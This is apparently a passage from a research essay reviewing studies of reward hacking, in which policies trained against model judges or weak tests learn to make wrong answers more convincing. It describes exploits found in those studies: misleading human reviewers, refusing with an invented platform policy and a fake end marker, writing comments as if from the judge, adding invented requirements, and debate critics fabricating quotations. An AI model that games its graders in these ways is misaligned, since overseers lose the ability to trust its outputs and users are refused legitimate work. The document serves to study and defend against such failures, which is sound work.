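A reviewer often just passes or fails an output. Suppose the written reward accepts a fraction p₁ of wrong outputs and the reviewer accepts a fraction p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases in which two models accept the same false claim. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

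p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the reward and the reviewer both have error rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the reviewer accepts a fraction p + ρ(1 − p) of the errors that the reward has already accepted. When p is 20 percent, she misses 20 percent of these errors if ρ is 0, half of them (like the colleague in the earlier example) if ρ is 0.375, and all of them if ρ is 1.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate across 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They recorded each model's yes-or-no judgments of statements from five datasets and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes too often, errors in the answers had an average correlation of 0.25. Errors in the main type of probe had a correlation of 0.28. Using probes cut false agreement from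 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims, but only because the probes were more accurate.

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation ρ between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. The formula shows why the gain is small. If both models accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Replacing one model with one that accepts 15 percent of false claims would reduce it as much, even with ρ still at 0.36. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so an engineer would learn more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

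Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share at least one mistake. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but only 2 to 11 percent could be proved false from such contradictions. In many of the other cases, a model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which is consistent and looks like a correct verdict.

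These results are limited because both models judged fixed claims that neither had written. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. The claims also had not been selected for being convincing, whereas training selects a policy's outputs for passing the reward.

### Nine judges worth two votes

A developer might hope to catch more errors by adding reviewers. Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. Their average error then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. A smaller panel of independent judges would have the same variance, and its size is the number of effective votes:

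n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish to calculate how many independent votes a panel of correlated judges is worth. Kohli's main estimate of the correlation is 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes. They would be worth exactly two if the correlation were about 0.44. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.39 even an enormous panel would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes.

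The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the first two datasets below, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the third, they chose the more plausible explanation of a situation. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. On RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses, much as a judge model does when it supplies a reward.

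| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Many of the items are ambiguous, but even where at least 80 percent of people agreed on the label, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

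People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same items would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli simulated these people by drawing from pooled labels, which hides any habits that particular individuals share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a larger difference between models and people in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research, and because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

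The evidence is mixed on whether judges from the same model family share more mistakes. In Kohli's study, correlations were only 0.05 higher between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check data about products sold online, found a bigger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still did better than any single judge.

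Effective votes measure how well a panel averages out mistakes of every kind, but a policy can exploit mostly one kind, wrong outputs that the panel accepts. The policy may find many more of these once it trains against the panel ("Training runs that made wrong answers more convincing").

### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

A model that writes tests can share a coding policy's mistake in two ways. In the running example, it might not test any list with repeated numbers, or it might test [7, 7, 3] but wrongly give 7 as the expected output.

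Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that models make the second kind of mistake more often after seeing faulty code. They collected programs by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, that ran without crashing but gave wrong outputs. They discarded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the hardest one to catch for each task. A model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one containing only the task description. A test caught the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. Tests written in the new conversation caught about 25 percent of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation caught about 14 percent.

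Tests written after the program often ran it on inputs that triggered the fault but still missed it, which suggests that their expected outputs were wrong. The number of tests and the amount of code they ran did not explain the difference. Asking the model to reason first, or to check its tests afterwards, did not remove it. Some tools may increase it by discarding any test that the current program fails. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, warns that this can remove the tests that expose a program's defects.

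A reward writer can avoid this effect by writing the tests before seeing any attempt, but three-quarters of the faults still got past tests written that way. Konstantinou and colleagues varied what the test writer saw, not which model wrote the tests, so we can't tell from their results whether the test writer shared the coder's misunderstanding or just wrote weak tests. Thinking of the right input is only part of the difficulty. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models had inputs that triggered the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour, yet even their corrected test suites caught at most about 30 percent of faults. Both experiments deliberately used faults that are hard to detect.

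*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares tests written by models with official tests from programming contests. Models' solutions did much better on tests the same model had written than on the official tests. Shared mistakes would produce this result, but so would tests that are easy for everyone. The paper also reports that model-written programs tend to fail in similar ways, while people's mistakes are more varied.

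One of their findings complicates the fourth premise. Test suites built by models missed bugs in human-written programs more often than bugs in model-written ones. If models' tests mainly missed the mistakes that models make, we would expect the opposite. Similar mistakes can help a test writer, because one good test may catch all of them. If no test catches them, they all pass, and the policy has a common, repeatable error to learn.

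The formula for effective votes applies to tests too. Suppose each test has a probability p of catching a given fault, and the tests' successes have correlation ρ. As the number of tests grows, Ma and colleagues show that the chance of catching the fault levels off at about

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

If p and ρ are both 0.1, the limit is 65 percent, no matter how many similar tests the writer adds. Large test suites do miss many errors in practice. Among model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests, the programming site LeetCode found errors in 20 percent of those for medium problems and 40 percent for hard ones.

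Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined which inputs models leave out of the tests they write. Four models from different families, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions. For true-or-false inputs, the tests tried each value about 93 percent of the time. They tried a negative number in only 24 percent of the cases where one was possible, a null (a missing value) in 35 percent, and an empty list or text in 39 percent. When the researchers deleted the code that handles an exception, the tests detected the change about one time in ten. All four models had the same weak spots, so replacing one with another would leave many of the same gaps.

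However, some gaps in the tests may lie outside the blind region. When GPT-5.4 planned its tests before writing them, the share of null inputs it covered rose from 33 to 66 percent. A model that remembers null inputs when it plans would probably recognise a program that mishandles them, so at least some of these gaps occur because the model didn't think of the case, and review can fix them. Human reviewers may need the same prompting, because people also tend to test mostly ordinary inputs.

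### Tests that reject correct work

When models write tests, their mistakes are often false negatives, which a policy mostly cannot exploit. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the problem. On 11 tasks (22 percent), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the correct one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened on 58 percent of tasks. Both models saw part of the correct patch, which a policy would not, and a patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. In the Sonnet 5.5 audit, only 22 percent of tasks had a passing patch that behaved differently on an input the task described.

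Sonnet 4 then wrote new tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (the 61.9 percent mentioned earlier) rejected the correct patch. The causes included wrong file paths and a check that reversed the documented behaviour. Gupta and Joshi find a similar pattern across the studies they survey, where tests written by models err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while judge models err mostly by accepting wrong ones.

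An engineer with a correct patch can find these defective tests automatically by running them on it. Rajan did this, then asked a judge model whether each remaining test would block its exploit. The judge said yes in 42 cases where running the test gave a clear result, and it was wrong in 16 of them. In all 16, both the correct patch and the exploit passed the test. The automatic check had already removed the tests that were too strict, so the remaining mistakes were ones a policy could use.

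Rajan also audited 873 patches that were included in another agent's training data because they passed their tests. Of these, 169 gave a different result from the correct patch on an input described in the task. One Claude model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes. A second agreed on 56 of those and added 32 others. Some were obvious cheats, such as a patch that recognised the tests' random numbers and looked up the answers. Others were less obvious, such as a patch that removed a login service's requirement for a secure connection. Models from one family wrote the extra checks and did all the reviewing, and no person labelled the cases. If these models miss the same kinds of errors, the count leaves out those wrong fixes, even though the reviewers largely agreed.

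### The policy and the writer of its reward

Few studies measure how much a policy's mistakes overlap with those of the model that wrote its reward. This overlap can change during training, so a measurement taken beforehand describes only the start of the run. Even if the policy's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's at first, training reinforces the ones that earn reward and discourages the rest, which can make the two sets of mistakes more alike although the writer never changes.

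The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Goel and colleagues, in which small models labelled the data used to train larger ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when its initial mistakes differed more from the smaller model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. But the larger model learned from labels rather than from a reward on its own outputs. Gupta and Joshi note that several central results on verifier errors in reinforcement learning rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. A single pairing cannot show whether a more closely related judge would have done more harm.

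Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one policy against rewards from several writers, some closely related to the policy and some not. The writers would need similar false-positive rates, because otherwise a difference in accuracy could look like a difference in overlap in mistakes. The researchers would also need to identify wrong outputs without relying on any of the models. They could then count, before and after training, how many accepted errors each writer and each outside reviewer recognised.

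## Training runs that made wrong answers more convincing

Testing the whole argument requires a task with known right answers, a reward that doesn't use them, and reviewers who judge the policy's answers before and after training. If the reviewers accept a larger share of the wrong answers after training, then training has made wrong answers more convincing.

### Reviewers with three or ten minutes

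*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings and then train a policy to score highly on it.

In the experiment's reading task, a policy built on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's ratings of such arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. In the programming task, a program earned full reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule to imitate their reviewers, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot study.

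Thirty-five experienced readers reviewed the answers about passages, with the passage available and three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew Python reviewed the programs, with ten minutes per program and the ability to run their own tests. Reviewers were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer. The false-positive rates below cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

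| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong answers. The reviewers had not become lazier. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both the original and the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained the same models with the true reward as a control, accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less.

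In one programming case, the original model's program passed 58 percent of the full test suite and the trained model's program passed 27 percent. Reviewers rejected the better program because its clear structure made the fault easy to find. The trained model's program was tangled but passed every test they wrote, so they accepted it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests that people write. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to pass easy tests writes code that passes other easy tests too. Either way, the reward and the reviewers had the same weakness because the researchers had built the reward to resemble the reviewers. The experiment therefore assumes the argument's fourth premise and tests what follows from it.

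### A policy that could not see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them off after 482. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, not the passage, so it could not have recognised the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time and invented support for it.

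Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In another run, they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the story again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, and they concluded that reward hacking had disappeared. That conclusion depends on defining reward hacking as a fall in accuracy. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed flat, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of that study that involved people.

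*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team defending both choices. The team says that many companies outside the leading laboratories also cut long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitated a person with no time to check a long article. The critics answer that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the set-up as ordinary practice. They object less to the programming result. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

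Reviewers with the passage in front of them did accept many more wrong answers after training, and the critique does not dispute this. It casts doubt on how often normal training would produce such answers. In the earlier formula u / (c + u), cutting the stories made c, the share of answers that were correct for good reasons, very small. When the full story was available, correct answers brought more reward, and the policy got better at the task.

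### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the same effect with model judges and a much clearer standard of correctness. The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with whole-number answers. In Zhou's version of self-play, one model, usually Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each question and then judged them. Training paired an answer the judge had accepted with one it had rejected and made the first more likely relative to the second. It ran for two rounds of 128 questions each. Zhou checked the results against the correct answers, which neither the policy nor the judge ever saw.

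Zhou also switched off the policy's usual reasoning and had it return a final answer with a short explanation. This held accuracy near 20 percent on problems the same model solves 93 percent of the time when it can reason, which left many errors for training to act on.

Over the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. To check that the answers had changed and not just the judge, Zhou had the original, untrained judge mark the wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65 percent of those written before training and 89 percent of those written after the first round. The accepted wrong answers had tidy structure and bad arithmetic. They were shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the result.

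In the oracle control, Zhou kept everything else the same but rewarded answers that matched the key. The gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation. The small gain in accuracy also shows that a policy in this restricted format could gain little accuracy even from a perfect reward. Zhou's policy was in a similar position to the one that could not see the story.

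This effect was not inevitable with a pass/fail reward. At the start, the judge accepted about 96 percent of correct answers and 65 percent of wrong ones, so a policy that produced only accepted answers, in their original proportions (the filtered model), would have become more accurate. Instead, the hacked share rose from about 72 to 79 percent, probably because a policy trained on 128 questions per round learns a style of answer better than it learns arithmetic, and the style carries over to new questions.

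### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, and let FPR and FNR be the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The judge passes a(1 − FNR) correct answers and (1 − a)FPR wrong ones. Subtracting a from the total gives

judge–truth gap = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR ≤ 1 − a.

The inequality holds because FPR cannot exceed 1 and the second term only reduces the gap. In other words, a judge cannot wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but an engineer can use it to see where a judge can do the most damage. Zhou's main run started with a ceiling of 0.791 and reached a gap of 0.735, or 93 percent of that ceiling.

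With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B scored 0.836 on a related set of problems, so the gap could be at most 0.164, and after self-play it was only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54 percent of the remaining errors. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions on which the model scored 0.893, the judge was slightly too harsh and its verdicts were not inflated. The judge's initial strictness also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13 percent of its own wrong answers, and self-play inflated its verdicts less.

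Difficulty alone is a poor guide to the danger. On hard competition problems, Qwen3-4B with reasoning was right 64 percent of the time, and the gap before training was 0.086. A smaller Qwen model writing programs was right only 30 percent of the time, and the gap before training was 0.275.

Selection alone can also widen the gap. Zhou had that smaller model rate its own programs and kept the one it rated highest. Increasing the number of candidates from one to sixteen raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

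### Judges that took no part in training

Zhou gave the same answers to other models. If self-play had only found quirks of Qwen3-4B, another judge would catch the new errors. The table shows how often each model accepted wrong answers, and its J, which is its acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | J, before → after |
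|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all accepting | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge did worse, though the transfer to Llama was modest. After training, all three model families accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. The table also qualifies the earlier theory of random errors, which treated J as a fixed property of the verifier. Here J fell because the policy's answers changed.

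The three judges accepted more errors together than independent judges would have (55 percent instead of 47). Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to one shared signal s, how plausible an answer looks. If judge i accepts a wrong answer with probability qᵢ(s), which rises with s, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

share accepted by all = E[q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] · E[q₂(s)] · E[q₃(s)].

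Suppose two judges each accept 90 percent of plausible wrong answers and 10 percent of implausible ones, and half the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge accepts 50 percent overall. If their decisions were independent, they would both accept 25 percent of the wrong answers. Instead, they both accept 41 percent, the average of 81 percent for plausible answers and 1 percent for implausible ones. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, they both accept 81 percent. The same reasoning applies to any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. The argument is weakest where it assumes that all the judges respond to the same signal. A judge that responded to a different signal could reject answers the others found plausible, and Llama's smaller rise suggests that Llama was partly such a judge.

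Zhou then used the three-judge panel as the training reward, rewarding an answer only if all three judges accepted it. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41 to 73 percent, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 56 percent of the wrong answers before training and 85 percent after. It had accepted 77 percent when the policy was trained against a single judge, although on a different number of questions. To get past three judges, the policy apparently had to make its wrong answers more convincing in general, so a fourth judge accepted more of them too.

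### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy depends on a second bound. Suppose the judge works out its own answer without being influenced by the policy's, and accepts only if the two match. When the policy's answer is wrong, the judge can accept it only by making the same mistake. So

FPR ≤ 1 − solve accuracy,

where solve accuracy is the judge's own accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou put it at 0.93, which gives a ceiling of 0.07.

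When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. This was ten times the ceiling, so its verdict must have depended on the answer it was shown. When Zhou made it write "My answer:" and a result before comparing, the rate fell to 1.2 percent, even though the policy's answer was still in view. A rate below the ceiling makes sense because two wrong answers seldom match exactly. A Llama judge improved almost as much. Hiding the policy's answer altogether gave nearly the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of correct answers.

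The hidden-answer version, when used as the reward during self-play, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat, as we would expect from the oracle control.

Zhou attributes the drop to the judge committing to an answer before it compares. The amount of work the judge did may also have mattered. The ordinary judge was already told to solve the problem independently, but it had at most 256 tokens and had to return only two scores and an explanation, which left little room for arithmetic. In the later runs with Gemma, the judge that solved problems blind could reason and had 2,048 tokens. An experiment that gave both kinds of judge the same token limit and ability to reason would separate the two possible causes.

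Under either explanation, the model could recognise these errors. Qwen3-4B accepted nine in ten of them when it gave a quick score, as it did for the reward, but rejected nearly all of them once it had solved the problem. Whether they belong to the blind region depends on whether the definition assumes the writer makes only the effort used for the reward or enough to solve the problem.

The remedy also requires a judge that can do the task and an answer it can match exactly. With the sixteen candidate programs, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. A judge that solves only 20 percent of the problems has a ceiling of 80 percent, which is too high to guarantee much.

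### Runs that went differently

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed near 24 percent in every run. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, and the judge's false-positive rate rose from 54 percent to between 75 and 82 percent. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly and the errors became no more convincing.

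The hacked answers in these runs grew longer, unlike Qwen's. Zhou had Qwen3-4B judge the first three runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35 percent to 62 and 64 percent in the two hacked runs and fell to 31 percent in the clean one. The clean runs show that a policy can train against an exploitable judge, with plenty of wrong answers available, and still not exploit it. They lasted only two rounds, though, and Zhou doesn't report whether more training would have changed that.

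Training against a judge model also did no measurable harm in Arunkumar and colleagues' access-rules experiment. The judge there only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest of the scoring. Zhou's judge had to decide whether the whole answer was right, so a plausible error could mislead it much more easily.

### A refusal that strong judges preferred

Zhou's judges were small. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that can reason at length is harder to fool. They used ordinary user requests, which have no answer key. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to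 8 billion parameters, against these judges.

Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first got almost full marks from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. The gold score kept rising for policies trained against reasoning judges, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so by the usual measure reasoning judges had solved the problem.

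When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the best-studied policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy.

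The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment and which compares pairs of answers for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6 percent on the benchmark's creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent, but 39.1 percent on its difficult prompts. A policy trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the difficult prompts. It did so by adding invented requirements to the user's request, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as real. Policies built on the two other models scored lower on the benchmark.

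One comparison suggests why the gold judge was fooled. The reasoning judges had first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well (85.1 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect). But policies trained against the judges that skipped it fooled only those judges, and the policies' gold scores fell. The first judges may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which an overall agreement score would hardly reveal. This can't be the full explanation, since GPT-4.1 supplied none of the training data.

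Several strong judge models missed these errors, but any human reader would easily see that a refusal with a fake policy is not a good essay. The result also shows the risk of using a model as the standard of truth in experiments, because without the manual check this one would have looked like a success.

### Errors that a stronger panel catches

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with a judge model checking each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many of those criteria were rejected by all three of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

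With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not climb. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

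The training judge wrongly gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, implied something it should have stated, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The policy triggered more of the mistakes the judge already made and did not move towards subtler kinds.

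Three frontier models could recognise these mistakes, so a developer could find them with better review. But stronger judges could not fix the rubric itself. Judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. When strong judges gave their overall opinion without the rubric, they preferred the original, because the trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included and did little to penalise errors.

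### A policy that could have learned the task

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that policies can learn to persuade even when they have a good way to find the right answer. Wen's reading policy, which couldn't see the story, and Zhou's policy, which couldn't reason, had no such way. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning intact, on difficult competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems and had no answer key.

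The policy's accuracy began slightly below the judge's and soon passed it, reaching 72.6 percent on new problems. Training with the real answers reached 77.3 percent, so the policy still had room to improve. Under the judge, however, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The policy had started to write comments as if it were the judge. About 90 percent of its answers contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. The judge's own replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less and repeated more of the policy's reasoning.

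Being able to earn reward by solving problems correctly therefore delays the problem but does not remove it. This fits the earlier analysis, in which a policy learns whatever raises its score fastest. Training improved the solutions while that was easy, but once the remaining problems were hard, persuading the judge raised the score faster.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem with debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticises each solution and earns whatever reward the first copy loses. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, which recovered 45 percent of the shortfall, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But the critics could hack the judge too. In early runs they won almost every time by writing long critiques, until the researchers set a word limit. Against a deliberately weakened judge, they made up quotations from the solutions they were criticising.

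This is the most capable policy in any of these experiments, and its exploits were among the crudest. A person reading a solution written as if it came from the judge would know something was wrong. Only Wen and colleagues measured whether people were fooled. Their policies had about 7 billion parameters, and their reviewers had minutes to decide. No experiment here tests whether training a frontier model produces errors that experts with ample time would miss. Frontier training also combines many tasks and graders. A trick that works on one judge may earn less reward in that mixture, or the mixture may favour policies that work out what each grader accepts, as the work on reward-seeking suggests.

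The experiments also mostly leave out the cycle of review, repair and retraining that is supposed to remove visible exploits. Liu and colleagues did part of it. After preliminary runs produced outputs written to trick the judge, they added a rule and other safeguards to its instructions before the main experiment, but the policy still learned the fake refusals. They then rewrote the gold judge's instructions to describe the new trick, and after several attempts it still gave the refusals high scores. The argument depends on reviewers being able to remove the exploits they recognise. Here the researchers recognised the exploit at once but could not get the gold judge to reject it, so the errors that survive review may include some that reviewers have recognised.

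## When checking an answer is easier than producing one

Most of the judges in those experiments failed at checking answers, even though many answers are far easier to check than to find. This difference is the main reason to hope that a reward writer can keep up with a policy's mistakes. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. Tools can widen the difference. *RLSR* (2025) gives the example of a judge that runs code to check an answer the policy had to reach by reasoning alone.

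A short test can show whether a factorisation or a completed sudoku is correct, but many other tasks have no such test. A proof with two hundred steps can fail at one of them, and a reader who doesn't know why that step is delicate will probably accept the proof. A long program can pass a thousand tests and still fail on another input. To judge a proposal for a new housing tax, a reviewer has to forecast how builders and tenants will respond, which is most of the work of writing a good proposal. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, makes the general point that spotting some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as avoiding them.

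### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the idea a precise form. Suppose a model f produces answers to a task and a verifier g, which may be the same model, scores each one. Multiply each answer's probability by a weight that depends on its score, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. If Q is the average true quality of the answers, the generator–verifier gap is

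gap(f, g) = Q(f reweighted by g) − Q(f).

On a single task, the gap equals the covariance between weight and quality divided by the average weight. It is positive whenever better answers tend to get higher weights, which even a mediocre verifier can achieve. If accepted answers have weight 1 and the rest 0, the reweighted model is the filtered model from the earlier sections. If the weight is exp(score/β), the reweighted model is the optimum of training with a KL penalty, so the gap measures what a policy would gain from training to that optimum against a fixed verifier.

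With pass/fail verdicts, the gap is easy to work out. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the verifier's false-positive rate and TPR (the true-positive rate) the share of correct answers that it accepts. Then a·TPR of all answers are correct and accepted, and (1 − a)·FPR are wrong and accepted. The precision, or share of accepted answers that are correct, is

precision = a·TPR / (a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR).

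The gap is the precision minus *a*, and the hacked share is 1 minus the precision. The table gives the precision for a verifier that accepts 95 percent of correct answers.

| Policy's accuracy | FPR 1% | FPR 10% | FPR 50% | FPR 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 96% | 70% | 32% | 21% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 97% | 88% | 81% |

When the policy is right 20 percent of the time, a verifier with a false-positive rate of 10 percent produces a gap of 50 points. At a false-positive rate of 90 percent, the gap is under 1 point, although the verifier still accepts nearly every correct answer. When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate can't exceed 1, so a verifier that already accepts most correct answers can improve much further only by rejecting more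 wrong ones.

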